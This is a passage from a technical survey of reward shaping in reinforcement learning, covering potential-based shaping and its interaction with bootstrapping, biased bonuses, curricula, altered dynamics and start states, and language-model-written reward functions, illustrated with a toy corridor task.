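The main objection to the argument is that few learners follow the exact gradient of the full return. Many bootstrap, replacing later rewards with their current estimates of them. Others cut returns short or start from hand-chosen action values. In the corridor, the offsetting shaping reward arrives later in the episode, so a learner that gives less weight to later rewards does not fully count it.

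For example, a Q-learner whose table starts at zero receives 0.134 for a step right from cell 5 and 0.04 − 0.149 = −0.109 for a step back onto the small object. After trying each action once, it prefers to go right, as would a learner whose table was initialized to the potential. The optimal policy is unchanged, but the learner reaches the far end of the corridor much sooner.

Policy gradient methods with a critic lie between these cases. A critic is a learned estimate of the state value. Schulman and colleagues estimate the advantage by summing the critic's one-step errors, r + γV(s′) − V(s), discounted by γλ instead of γ, where λ is an adjustable parameter between 0 and 1. They point out that each error is a shaped reward with the critic as the potential. At λ = 1, the critic's later values cancel in the sum, and the critic only reduces variance. At a lower λ, the steeper discount keeps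 these values from cancelling completely, so the estimate is biased unless the critic is accurate.

The same algebra shows what happens to a designer's potential. If the critic starts at zero, shaping changes the advantage estimate at s₀ by

−Φ(s₀) + γ(1 − λ)[Φ(s₁) + γλΦ(s₂) + (γλ)²Φ(s₃) + …]

At λ = 1 only the first term remains, and it is the same for every action. At λ = 0.95, the bracket favours actions that lead to higher potentials over the next 15 steps or so. For the untrained agent in cell 5, the bracket favours going right by about 0.15, twice the amount by which the small object favours turning back.

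This push fades as the critic learns. An accurate critic in the shaped environment estimates V(s) − Φ(s), and the one-step error becomes

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The potential cancels at every value of λ. Shaping can therefore steer such a learner early in training, while the critic's estimates for the shaped rewards are still inaccurate. It no longer helps an agent that has settled at the small object and has an accurate critic for the states around it.

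A designer can also shorten the horizon on purpose. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does this and supplies a guess at each state's value to make up for the rewards the agent no longer takes into account. Its agents learned faster on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and the paper attributes the gain to the combination of the shorter horizon and the guessed values. This method gives up the guarantee because a shorter horizon makes the reshaped task less like the original and adds bias.

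### If the potential were perfect

In the extreme case from the previous section, the potential equals the optimal state value V\*. The expected shaped reward for an action is then Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), which is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one, so an agent that looks only one step ahead acts optimally. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes this as a reward horizon of one, because a single step is enough to judge an action. Laud calls the ideal shaping reward "opportunity value", the benefit of being in the state an action leads to instead of the current one.

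Even a perfect potential doesn't help a learner that uses full returns. Such a learner counts everything its current, poor policy will do after the next step, and the later shaping rewards cancel the first one. To benefit from the potential, the learner has to ignore the future, so the learner must change as well as the reward. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, by Jeon, Heim and colleagues, describes a 2022 robotics study in which Westenbroek and colleagues ignored future rewards entirely. They trained directly on hardware with a discount factor of zero, using a value function obtained in simulation. When the value function was too inaccurate, they had to raise the discount factor.

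A designer who knows V\*, the rewards and where each action leads doesn't need to train an agent. If the designer knows only V\*, the agent still has to try the actions, but it faces a separate one-step problem in each state.

Small errors in the potential matter much more to an agent that looks only one step ahead. The optimal values for the corridor without small objects, 0.99^(13 − x), look like a nearly perfect potential for the real game. With this potential, a step right from cell 5 has a shaped reward of 0. A step left loses 0.018 through the potential but gains 0.04 from the small object, for a total of 0.022, so the agent steps left. In cell 4, stepping right is better, so the agent moves back and forth between the two cells until the episode ends.

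Even the exact number of steps to the goal can be the wrong potential when rewards are discounted. *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning* (2021) bases its potentials on heuristics from planning programs, which estimate the number of steps left. With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.99, a state 100 steps from the goal has an optimal value of −63.4, not −100. A learner given −100 as the potential still has to learn the difference of 36.6, so the paper discounts the heuristic before using it.

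### Shifting the potential

A perfect potential can also fail because of a Q-learner's initial action values. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) used V\* as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid, where the agent had to travel from one corner to the opposite one. The agent did not converge in 100,000 steps when its action values started all at 1 or all at −1.

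Since the best action has a shaped reward of zero, initial action values of 1 are optimistic, and the agent has to try every action, possibly many times. If the values start at −1, which is pessimistic, the agent keeps repeating whichever poor action it tried first. Starting at zero worked quickly but took a long time to settle, because untried actions had the same value as good ones, and starting just below zero solved this.

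A neural network has no table to fill in, so Müller and Kudenko adjust the potential instead. If all action values start at Q₀, the first update raises the value of an action only if its shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. A useful potential should put steps to more promising states above this threshold and all other steps below it. They therefore add a constant to the potential of every state that does not end an episode:

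Φ_b(s) = Φ(s) − b/(1 − γ)

This adds b to the reward for every ordinary step. If the task gives a reward r on each of these steps, setting b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r cancels the influence of both r and the starting values Q₀.

They tested the formula on a grid with a table-based Q-learner, γ = 0.95, a limit of 250 steps per episode and a potential based on the true distance to the goal. In the first version of the task, only the goal gave a reward, and the Q-values started at −1, 0 or 1. For each starting value, the agent reached the optimal policy within 250,000 training steps only with the matching shift. The other shifts brought no improvement, although they don't change which policies are optimal and the potential ranked the cells perfectly.

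In the second version, each step gave a reward of −1. Again only the matching shift worked, but some runs failed even with it. With a table that starts at zero, b is 1 and the constant is −20. Since the potential has to be zero where an episode ends, the last step of every episode, even one cut off by the time limit, gets about 20 extra reward. Some agents learned to return to a cell where an earlier episode had run out of time and moved in and out of it. Runs either converged very quickly or did not converge at all.

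The shift also made a large difference to deep Q-learners, which replace the table with a neural network. Müller and Kudenko trained ten agents for each setting on two standard problems:

- **Cart Pole.** The agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns 1 per step. The potential was higher the more upright the pole stood. With b at zero or below, agents learned faster and ended with better policies than without shaping. With b above zero, their performance stayed close to zero.
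- **Mountain Car.** The agent must rock a car out of a valley at a cost of 1 per step, and the potential was the car's speed. Only b = 0 and b = 1 solved the task reliably, and b = 1, the value that offsets the cost per step, gave the best policies.

Changing the scale of the potential cannot replace the shift. The shaped reward for stepping onto the goal is the goal reward minus the potential of the state before it. If the table starts at zero and the goal reward is 1, that potential has to stay below 1 for this step to look worthwhile too. With the corridor potential x/7, cell 13 has a potential of 1.86, so the first step onto the star earns −0.86. A Q-learner moves quickly to the end of the corridor and then avoids the star until its estimates have come down. Halving the potential to x/14 avoids this problem.

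Shaping can also give the wrong signal when the potential changes gradually, as it does when a robot moves a few millimetres at a time. Discounting multiplies the next state's potential by γ, so the agent receives a positive shaping reward only if the potential rises by more than (1 − γ)/γ times its current value. At γ = 0.99 that is about 1%, and the agent loses reward for any smaller step in the right direction. If the potential is negative, small steps in the wrong direction earn a positive reward. Müller and Kudenko show that a continuous potential cannot avoid both errors. They propose using 32 to the power Φ as the potential. With the right shift, any improvement in Φ above roughly 0.003 then earns a positive reward at γ = 0.99, wherever the agent is.

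Gupta and colleagues encountered a related problem when they turned advice about actions into a potential. They set Φ(s, a) to a fixed bonus for each action that agreed with a good Cart Pole policy. An agent that keeps following the advice then receives γ times the bonus minus the bonus, which is negative. These agents balanced the pole for about 9 steps out of 500, while agents with advice from a bad policy reached 500. The guarantee did not apply because the potential depended on the action and the agents did not add it back when choosing actions.

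### Noise and poorly estimated potentials

Randomness in the reward is a separate problem, and potential-based shaping doesn't remove it. The shaping term depends only on the states before and after the step, so it doesn't change the coin flip at the corridor's dot. The agent still has to average over repeated samples, as Laud notes of random rewards in general.

What shaping can change is the variance of the gradient estimate. Suppose an episode consists of one step, and its reward averages 0.04 and varies by plus or minus 0.1 whichever action the agent takes. The variance of the REINFORCE update is then proportional to

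(0.04 − Φ)² + 0.01

The second term is the noise in the reward, which no potential reduces. Without shaping, the total variance is 0.0116, and the best possible potential, 0.04, reduces it only to 0.01. A potential of 1 raises it to 0.93, 80 times the original. Gupta and colleagues derive the general result that a positive potential increases the variance once it exceeds twice a weighted average of the reward. Overestimates this large are easy to make when rewards are sparse. For example, the potential x/7 is 0.71 in cell 5, several times the reward an untrained agent can expect to collect from there.

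Designers often estimate the potential from data, which introduces the noise a second time. Suppose a designer estimates the value of each corridor cell by averaging 25 returns, each of which includes one flip of the dot. The values are around 0.9, and the error is about 0.02 per cell. The true potential separates a step right from a step left by only about 0.02, while the errors in the two neighbouring cells combine to about 0.03. The estimated potential therefore favours the wrong direction in roughly a quarter of the cells. An agent that looks one step ahead would not recover from this, but one that learns from full returns would, because the error telescopes away along with the rest of the potential.

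An estimate from a stuck policy is more systematically wrong, and more data does not correct it. A hovering agent's returns are highest around the small object. If these returns supply the potential, a step right from cell 5 has a shaped reward of about −0.04 and a step back has zero, so the shaping now encourages the agent to stay where it is. The critic in an actor-critic method is a potential of this kind, since it learns from the current policy's returns. Schulman and colleagues warn that such bias can lead a learner to a poor solution that is not even a local optimum, however many samples it collects.

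### A running robot

Much of the evidence for potential-based shaping comes from grids and other small problems. Jeon and colleagues tested it on a simulated humanoid robot that had to run and turn at commanded speeds, using a policy that controlled ten leg joints. The basic rewards covered speed and turning, with penalties for falling, jerky movement and excessive force. Three shaping terms encouraged an upright body, a body height of 0.6 metres, and legs that stayed symmetrical and did not twist.

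The researchers compared the basic rewards alone, the basic rewards with the three terms added directly at every step, and the basic rewards with the same terms used as potentials. They trained ten policies in each condition and scored them all on the basic rewards.

| | Basic rewards only | Direct shaping | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance between the ten runs | 2.025 | 1.905 | 0.946 |
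| Average body height | not reported | 0.596 m | 0.639 m |
| Final return | between the other two | slightly lower | slightly higher |

Potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally, and its main advantage was that it needed less tuning. When Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each shaping term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value, the policies trained with potential-based shaping changed little. With direct shaping, large weights made the robot pursue the shaping terms at the expense of running. A large reward for an upright body was especially harmful, because a runner's torso naturally leans and sways. Direct shaping also held the robot's body close to the 0.6 metre target height, while potential-based shaping let it run with its body higher.

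One result seems to contradict the argument about local optima. With the basic rewards alone, the robot tended to run with its legs turned inward. This probably helped it stay upright early in training, but it kept the gait and often fell in fast turns. Both kinds of shaping corrected the gait, so if the gait was a local optimum, potential-based shaping helped the learner escape it.

The experiment departs from the exact argument in two ways, either of which could explain this. First, the learner used λ = 0.95 and collected only 24 steps, about a quarter of a second, before relying on its critic to estimate the rest of the return, so the potential could affect learning early in training. Second, Jeon and colleagues found training unstable with the standard formula and dropped the discount from the potential term, using Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This equals the standard shaping reward plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′),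 so with the learner's discount factor of 0.99, the robot also received the potential as a direct reward, multiplied by 0.01.

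## Extra rewards that change what the agent is optimising

A shaping reward that isn't potential-based can free an agent from a local optimum because it changes the objective. Let B(π) be the expected discounted sum of the extra rewards under policy π. The agent maximises J(π) + B(π) instead of J(π). With potential-based shaping, B is the same for every policy. Otherwise, B can increase where J decreases, so a local optimum of J may no longer be a local optimum of the sum. The sum can also have local optima that J doesn't have.

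The algebra also limits the damage. Let π\* be the best policy for the original task and π′ the best policy with the extra rewards. Since π′ maximises the sum, J(π′) + B(π′) is at least J(π\*) + B(π\*), which rearranges to

J(π\*) − J(π′) ≤ B(π′) − B(π\*)

Compared with the best policy for the task alone, the best policy with extra rewards never loses more on the task than it gains in extra reward. The risk depends on how much extra reward an agent can collect by ignoring the task.

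### Three bonuses in the corridor

In the corridor, the form of the bonus matters a great deal. The table compares a one-time milestone bonus, a repeated per-step bonus and a distance penalty, assuming no slips. The last column gives the alternative behaviour that each one most encourages.

| Extra reward | Straight walk to the star | Hovering at the small object | New alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
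| None | 0.92 | 0.48 | none |
| 0.2 on first reaching cell 6 | 1.11 | 0.48 | 0.63 (touch cell 6, then hover) |
| 0.2 for every move right | 3.54 | 3.49 | 3.79 (pace between cells 12 and 13) |
| −0.03 per cell of distance to the star, every step | −1.71 | −7.18 | −0.45 (step into a hole behind the start) |

Without the milestone bonus, a hovering agent that continues right from cell 5 with a small probability p loses about 0.44p. With the bonus, it gains 0.2 where it previously gave up 0.04, a net gain of about 1.8p, so hovering is no longer a local optimum. But the bonus leads the agent only as far as cell 6, so the designer would need more milestones to lead it to the star. The state must also record whether the agent has already received the bonus.

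A milestone off the direct route can change the best policy. If it lay at the end of a side passage three cells deep, the detour would delay reaching the star by six steps and lower the task return by about 0.05. Any bonus above 0.06 would make the detour worthwhile. But the agent can collect the bonus only once, so a bonus of 0.2 can never lower the task return by more than 0.2.

**The per-step bonus.** A bonus of 0.2 for a move right and nothing for a move left is the same as 0.1 for every move, plus 0.1 for each cell gained and minus 0.1 for each cell lost. Half of the bonus therefore rewards the agent for keeping the episode going, and reaching the star ends it. The same fault kept the bicycle circling. Above about 0.16 per move, pacing next to the star is better than reaching it. Yet the hovering agent stays stuck until the bonus exceeds about 0.5, because a longer excursion contains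 no more moves right than ordinary hovering does, so any bonus large enough to free the agent also makes pacing next to the star better than reaching it.

With a distance penalty, an agent that spends a step in cell 6 instead of cell 4 avoids two cells' worth of penalty and gives up 0.04 in reward. A penalty above 0.02 per cell therefore stops the agent hovering, and the straight walk remains far better than hovering, so the penalty works in this corridor. But if a hole behind cell 0 ended the episode without reward, the agent could escape all further penalties on its first move, and would prefer to do so at any penalty above about 0.013 per cell. Every penalty large enough to stop the hovering would then also make the hole the best destination.

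### Why designers use them anyway

Most successful robot controllers have nevertheless learned from rewards of this kind. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) reports that practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping and design rewards by hand, accepting that these may change the objective. Its examples include a robot hand that manipulates objects and the agents that learned to play the video game Dota 2.

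Designers have good reasons to add such rewards. A guarantee about the optimal policy is of little use if the agent will never come near that policy, and a small, known distortion may be acceptable if it lets the agent learn the task at all. In robotics, many of the extra terms also describe behaviour the designer wants. A robot that reaches its target with violent jerks may damage itself, so a penalty on jerks corrects an incomplete objective. In the humanoid experiment by Jeon and colleagues, such terms did little harm as long as their weights were well tuned.

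### How far ahead a learner must look

Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, explain the speed of shaped learning by the reward horizon, the number of steps a learner must look ahead to choose a good action. Formally, an environment has a reward horizon of H if, in every state that some near-optimal policy visits, any action within ε of the best over the next H steps is also within 2ε of the best over the whole task. Both bounds need to hold only with high probability.

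In cell 5 of the corridor, an agent must count at least nine steps of reward to take the star into account. With a shorter horizon, it considers only the small object and turns back. A one-time bonus of 0.2 in cell 9 would reduce the horizon needed to five steps, since the agent could find the bonus first and then look for the star from there. Laud generalises this as subgoal shaping, in which the distance between subgoals sets the horizon.

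Laud's thesis analyses a simple algorithm that tries every possible plan of H steps from a state and keeps the best. With |A| actions and at most b possible next states for each, there are up to

b^(H−1) · |A|^H

plans. In the corridor, where b and |A| are both 2, this comes to 2 plans at H = 1, 512 at H = 5 and 131,072 at H = 9. The exponential growth comes partly from trying whole plans separately. On a grid, only 2H² + 2H + 1 cells lie within H steps, and Laud expects that an algorithm that shares information between plans could learn in polynomial time.

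A reward can have a short horizon and still be wrong. Laud points out that a designer could attach a huge reward to a randomly chosen action, which would reduce the horizon to one and quickly teach the agent the wrong behaviour. Laud therefore also requires that the action that looks best within the horizon be nearly optimal in the original task. Littman (2022) adds a second criterion for fast learning, which is that the designer should make the gap in value between the best action and the others as wide as possible.

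### A proved gain and its assumptions

The theorem in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* concerns UCBVI, an algorithm that estimates the transition probabilities from experience and adds a bonus for actions it has seldom tried. The designer supplies a guess Ṽ(s) at the value of each state. Gupta and colleagues scale the exploration bonus by this guess, so the algorithm spends less effort on states with a low guess. They also cap each estimated state value at βṼ(s), where β ≥ 1 allows for error in the guess.

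The cap can let the agent rule out whole regions. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a maze, where the optimal value is 0.9, and the cap on the first cell of the left wing is 0.5. Once the agent has stepped left often enough to learn where that leads, it never needs to go there again. If there is no other way into the wing, it can ignore the rest of it, however large. The number of visits this takes grows with the square of the largest cap and shrinks with the square of the gap between the optimal value and the cap, which is 0.4 here.

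Let L be the length of an episode, T the number of episodes and n the number of states that the cap cannot eliminate. Apart from logarithmic factors, the main term in the bound on total regret is

L · β · Ṽmax · √(n · |A| · T)

where Ṽmax is the largest guess. The comparable bound without shaping has L² in place of L · β · Ṽmax, and counts all the states instead of n. With 30 steps, a largest guess of 1 and β = 1.5, the first change alone replaces 900 by 45. These are upper limits on regret, so actual learning need not speed up by the same factor.

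The proof assumes that there is a finite table of states, that rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1, and that each state can occur at only one time step in an episode. It also requires that the true optimal value never exceed βṼ(s). If the guess is too low along the best route, the cap may eliminate that route. The designer does not need to know β in advance, because the algorithm can choose among several candidates during training.

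Gupta and colleagues tested the method on small mazes, using guesses of the optimal values made by multiplying the true values by random factors. Shaping helped most in a corridor with a long irrelevant arm and much less in one where all exploration led the same way. Neither the theorem nor these tests cover the usual practice of adding a fixed bonus to a policy gradient learner's reward. In the tested method, the guess guides exploration, and its influence fades as the agent gathers data.

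### Keeping the benefit and limiting the harm

A designer can also withhold the conflicting terms until the agent has learned the task. Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, study robots with penalties for jerks, effort or abrupt acceleration. Such a robot may settle on standing still, which avoids the penalties. Their reward is

(1 − w) · (task reward) + w · (behaviour reward)

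Training starts with w = 0. When the task reward stops improving and is at least 1.5 times what a random policy gets, w rises gradually to its target. The program stores both rewards for every past step, so it can reuse old experience by recomputing the total as w changes.

On four manipulation tasks with w = 0.25, this raised the average success rate from 62.1% to 97.6%. On a mobile robot, the rate rose from 52.4% to 65.8%. The averages come from three runs per setting. At higher weights, success fell with the curriculum as well, but stayed above the baseline. The method also requires a task that the agent can learn in the first stage. In the corridor, a random walker would rarely reach the star even if the designer withheld the reward for the small object at first.

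Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, address the traps that distance rewards create. If a wall separates the agent from its goal, the agent may have to move further away to get around it, and a reward for closeness holds it against the wall. Their method, Sibling Rivalry, runs two episodes from the same start towards the same goal. Each episode treats the place where the other ended as an "anti-goal" to avoid. An episode that fails receives

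min(0, −distance to the goal + distance to the anti-goal)

If both episodes end against the wall, 3 units from the goal, each receives −3. If one instead ends 6 units from the goal and 7 from that spot on the wall, it receives 0, even though it finished further from the goal. The learner usually leaves the closer of two failed episodes out of its updates, because that episode probably ended in the trap. Once one of the pair reaches the goal, the goal and the anti-goal coincide, so the two distances cancel and only the original sparse reward remains.

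In a two-dimensional maze, a standard policy gradient learner failed in all five runs with the plain distance reward and succeeded in all five with Sibling Rivalry. Trott and colleagues also found that an agent could get stuck in a task without walls, where it had to reproduce a pattern on a 13-by-13 grid by switching cells on and off. Early random switches usually made the pattern worse, so the agent learned never to switch cells. Sibling Rivalry prevented this. In the longest U-shaped mazes, however, it worked only with a carefully chosen threshold for including the closer episode. The designer must also be able to repeat a start and goal at will.

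A third approach corrects the extra reward during training. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very sparse rewards. Some earlier methods preserve the optimal policy by subtracting the whole bonus at the end of the episode. Because of discounting, the later the deduction comes, the larger it must be. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 at the start of a 1,000-step episode requires a deduction of about 23,000 at the end. Agents trained this way never scored. Fading the bonus out worked at first, but performance dropped sharply as the bonus approached zero.

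Their own method, ADOPS, keeps separate value estimates for the game's reward and the bonus. If an action is worse than the current policy's average on the game's reward alone, ADOPS lowers the bonus just enough to keep the action worse than average on the total reward. If the action is at least as good as the average, ADOPS raises the bonus where necessary to keep it at least as good on the total. All versions of ADOPS scored higher on average than the plain bonus. The improvement was statistically significant for the best version, which phased in the correction during training (p = 0.038). The proof that ADOPS preserves the optimal policies assumes that the value estimates are accurate and that training never settles on a policy when changing one action in one state would clearly improve it.

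ADOPS suits a game where the agent has not yet scored. All estimates of the game's reward are then about zero, so no action counts as worse, and the correction doesn't stop the bonus from encouraging exploration. In the corridor, however, going right from cell 5 is worse than a hovering agent's current policy, so ADOPS would cancel any bonus that made leaving attractive.

### When a language model writes the reward

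Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write reward functions as short programs. Most of their tasks were grid worlds with sparse rewards, in which an agent might have to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They identified three types of failure:

- **Reward flooding.** Repeated small payments outweigh the task. One program paid 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded in about 5% of episodes.
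- **Misunderstood interface.** The program confuses the numbers that stand for actions, or reads information that the environment does not provide.
- **Weak shaping.** The bonuses are too small to guide the agent. This was rarer and harder to tell apart from other learning problems.

To repair a reward, they trained an agent on it for 500 episodes and ran automatic checks. The checks flagged possible flooding when the shaped reward was high but the success rate was below 20%, and possible weak shaping when both were low. The language model then rewrote its program using the results and warnings, up to three times. The table gives average success rates over ten runs, in per cent.

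| Task | No shaping | First program | After repairs | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| MultiRoom-N6 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

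Longer training doesn't explain the improvement on the first two tasks, because agents without shaping reached only 4.7% on DoorKey-8×8 and 12.9% on KeyCorridor when trained for as many episodes as the repair process used. Having the language model attempt the program again wasn't enough either. When it was given only the numerical results, without a description of common failures, the KeyCorridor result fell to 11.5%. Adding a general list of failures to avoid, with no diagnosis of the particular program, brought the result back to 70.7%.

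Much of the benefit may therefore come from better instructions. Wang and colleagues tested this with three language models that received the list and a full description of the interface from the start. On KeyCorridor, repairs raised the success rate from 84.2% to 99.9% with Claude Opus 5 but lowered it from 52.1% to 46.5% with Haiku. None of the six comparisons across two tasks was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

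The checks can also do harm. The simulated robot Hopper earns reward for moving and has no definition of success, so its recorded success rate was always zero. The flooding check therefore raised an alarm every time, and the language model removed useful parts of the reward. The resulting agents averaged a return of 525, against 882 for agents trained on the ordinary reward for the same number of episodes.

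### Bad rewards and unreachable states

Flooding, misread action numbers and badly chosen weights are faults of a particular reward function. The agent collects the relevant experience but receives the wrong reward for it, so a better reward function can correct the problem. The same is true of the robot that stands still and the agent that paces beside the star.

Other failures would occur with any reward function. Two reward functions that assign the same rewards to every step the agent has experienced give it the same training data, even if they differ elsewhere. For example, a bonus for opening a door has no effect until the agent first opens the door. More episodes or better exploration may help it do so, but a larger bonus will not.

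A designer cannot tell from success rates alone which kind of failure has occurred. Wang and colleagues think reward shaping alone cannot solve BlockedUnlockPickup, where no agent's average success rate exceeded 0.8%. But their results are equally consistent with poorly chosen rewards, since more closely spaced milestones might have led the agent through the task. To tell the difference, the designer has to check which states the agent visits.

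In the corridor, a hovering agent that steps off to the right slips into cell 6 in about one episode in eight, so it would soon find a bonus there. It almost never slips as far as cell 13, so a bonus there, however large, would have no effect on it unless other rewards first led it through the cells between or some episodes began closer to the star.

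## Changing the transition dynamics or the starting states

An agent's policy, the transition dynamics and the starting states determine which states it visits. The reward affects these visits only by changing the policy. If the designer changes the dynamics or the starting states instead, even an untrained or stuck policy reaches different states, beginning with the first episode.

### What counts as altered dynamics or altered starts

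In the original environment, an episode starts in state s with probability ρ(s), and action a leads from s to s′ with probability P(s′|s, a). A designer can train the agent with different transition probabilities, P̃, or a different starting distribution, μ. The states, actions, rewards and discount factor stay the same, and the policy must still perform well under the original P and ρ.

Changing the starting states is safer than changing the dynamics. The optimal action values Q\*(s, a) do not depend on where episodes begin, so a policy that is optimal from every state in training is also optimal in the original environment. A small neural network may not be able to do well in every state, in which case the starting states influence where it does badly. Changing the dynamics changes Q\*, so the best action in a state may differ between the two environments.

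An exploration bonus changes the reward. Hiding the small object from the corridor agent changes its observations, so the agent can no longer tell some situations apart, but the corridor responds to each move as before. Random exploration is part of the learning algorithm, although it can look like a change to the dynamics. An agent that picks a random action on 20% of steps moves exactly like an agent whose environment overrides its choice with a random action on 20% of steps. But the exploring agent attributes the result to the random action it took, while the agent in the altered environment attributes it to the action it chose before the override.

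Ending episodes early is an easily overlooked way to change the transition dynamics. *ManipTrans* (2025), a method for training robot hands to copy recorded human movements, ends an episode as soon as the object strays too far from its recorded path, whereas the original environment would have continued.

### A controller between the agent and the world

Bignold and colleagues list smaller action sets and easier dynamics as separate ways of modifying an environment. The two overlap when a designer puts a controller between the policy and the robot. The policy outputs u, and the controller converts it into an ordinary action f(s, u). The physics stays the same, but the agent now faces the dynamics

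P̃(s′|s, u) = P(s′|s, f(s, u))

Suppose a controller in the corridor repeats each chosen direction for seven steps. The agent can make four full choices within the 30 steps, and two rights in a row take it from cell 0 or cell 7 to the star or beyond halfway. Of the 16 equally likely sequences of four choices, 8 contain two rights in a row. If the wall holds the agent in place and we ignore slips, an untrained agent reaches the star in half of its episodes. The agent also cannot hover beside the small object, because it cannot turn round there.

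Unlike weaker gravity, a controller can stay in place after training. The policy and the controller together form an ordinary policy for the original environment. But the controller permanently rules out some behaviour. With seven-step moves, for example, the agent could never stop in cell 10.

Work on robot hands uses such controllers. *Learning Stable In-Grasp Manipulation in a Non-Dropping Action Space* (2026) converts the policy's actions so that a simulated hand explores only stable grasps. In *DexMachina*, Mandi, Hou and colleagues (2025) train two hands to copy a human demonstration. Their controller starts from the recorded wrist movements, and the policy corrects these movements and controls the fingers directly. The researchers found that restricting the wrists this way made learning much more efficient. But a controller that prevents drops would also prevent throwing and catching,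 which Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a simulated hand in *Learning Adaptable Dexterous Skills via Hybrid Dexterous Mimicking*.

### Why the visits matter

The distribution mismatch coefficient, which explained the plateau in the long chain, also explains how altered starts help. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* defines it with separate starting distributions for training and for the task:

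largest value over all states s of d\*(s) / μ(s)

Here d\*(s) is the discounted share of time an optimal policy spends in s when it starts from the original distribution ρ. The designer controls only the denominator, μ.

The first step of an episode makes up a share 1 − γ of its discounted time. If episodes start in state s with probability μ(s), the agent therefore spends at least (1 − γ)μ(s) of its discounted time in s, whatever its policy. The policy gradient weights each state by its share of discounted time, so every state where episodes can start has some weight in the gradient.

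*On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that such a ratio is finite only if the training distribution covers every state that the target distribution covers. If the training distribution is uniform, the ratio is at most the number of states. In the corridor, if we count only the agent's position in the 14 cells before the star, an agent that walks straight spends 7.6% of its discounted time in cell 0 and less in each later cell. Uniform starts give each cell a share of 7.1%, so the ratio is about 1.07. If every episode starts in cell 0, the ratio is infinite, because the starts alone do not guarantee that the agent ever reaches the other cells.

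Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020), in *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, build on this analysis, which they trace to Kakade and Langford (2002). They adapt a theorem showing that, for one gradient method, the number of updates sufficient to reach a nearly optimal policy grows with the square of the mismatch, so halving the mismatch cuts this number to a quarter. This number is an upper bound, and an agent may need fewer updates.

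They also show how a sequence of easier situations can make the mismatches from separate subtasks add up instead of multiplying. In their hunting task, the agent has to pick up an axe, catch a deer and eat the food. If each of k subtasks takes H correct steps and there are |A| actions, the mismatch for an untrained agent is about |A|^(kH). If food lies nearby at first, and axes are within easy reach once it runs out, the agent can learn one subtask at a time, and the mismatches add up to about k|A|^H. With six actions and three subtasks of four steps each, the total falls from 2.2 billion to 3,888. The formal version assumes that an untrained agent can cope with the first situation, that each situation resembles the one before and that the last is the original environment.

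The argument is weaker for altered dynamics. Changing the dynamics can bring the states the learner visits closer to those an optimal policy visits, but the learner then estimates advantages in the altered environment. The extra visits help only if the actions that work in the altered environment also work in the original. Co-Reyes and colleagues prove their result on sequences only for altered starting states.

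### The corridor with a gust or a later start

The table gives the chance of reaching the star within 30 steps under two changes to the corridor. In the first, a gust carries the agent one cell to the right on a fixed fraction of steps, whatever it chooses. In the second, there is no gust, but episodes start further along the corridor. The hovering agent, from the first section, tries to go left in every cell beyond the small object and moves right from those cells only when it slips.

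| Training environment | Untrained agent | Hovering agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with any reward | 1.6% to 2.1% | about 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Gust on 20% of steps | 13% to 16% | below 0.01% |
| Gust on 50% of steps | 73% to 76% | roughly 10% |
| Start in cell 7 | 20% | about 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Start in cell 10 | 47% | about 10⁻⁸ |
| Start in cell 13 | 86% | 1% |
| Start in a random cell from 0 to 13 | 28% | 0.07% |

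The weaker gust makes an untrained agent about eight times as likely to find the star, but it barely helps an agent that already hovers. The stronger gust carries even the hovering agent to the star in about one episode in ten. On the way, the agent passes through cell 13, where going right reaches the star immediately and going left reaches it only if the gust blows. Once the agent learns to go right in cell 13, going right also becomes the better choice in cell 12, and so on back towards the small object.

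Helping the agent more can make it learn less. If the gust blows on half of the steps, the agent's choice matters only on the other half. If it blows on every step, the agent always reaches the star, but it has nothing to learn because all actions have the same value.

Changing the starting states can also remove the local optimum. When the hovering agent started at the small object, going right with a small probability p gained it only about p⁹. From cell 13, a single move right earns 1, while walking back to hover for the remaining steps earns about 0.37, so going right with probability p gains about 0.63p per episode.

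An agent that always starts in cell 10 and learns to go right may rarely visit the earlier cells, so it could still get stuck at the small object if placed in cell 0. Designers can avoid this by gradually moving the start backwards from the goal or by drawing it uniformly from all cells. Uniform starts also meet the coverage condition in Bhandari and Russo's result on local optima.

### Lighter robots, weaker gravity and stickier fingers

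In *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem* (2000), published two years after the bicycle that rode in circles, Randløv changed the dynamics instead of the reward. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems credit Randløv with first formalising "training wheels", temporary changes to a system's dynamics that make it easier to learn.

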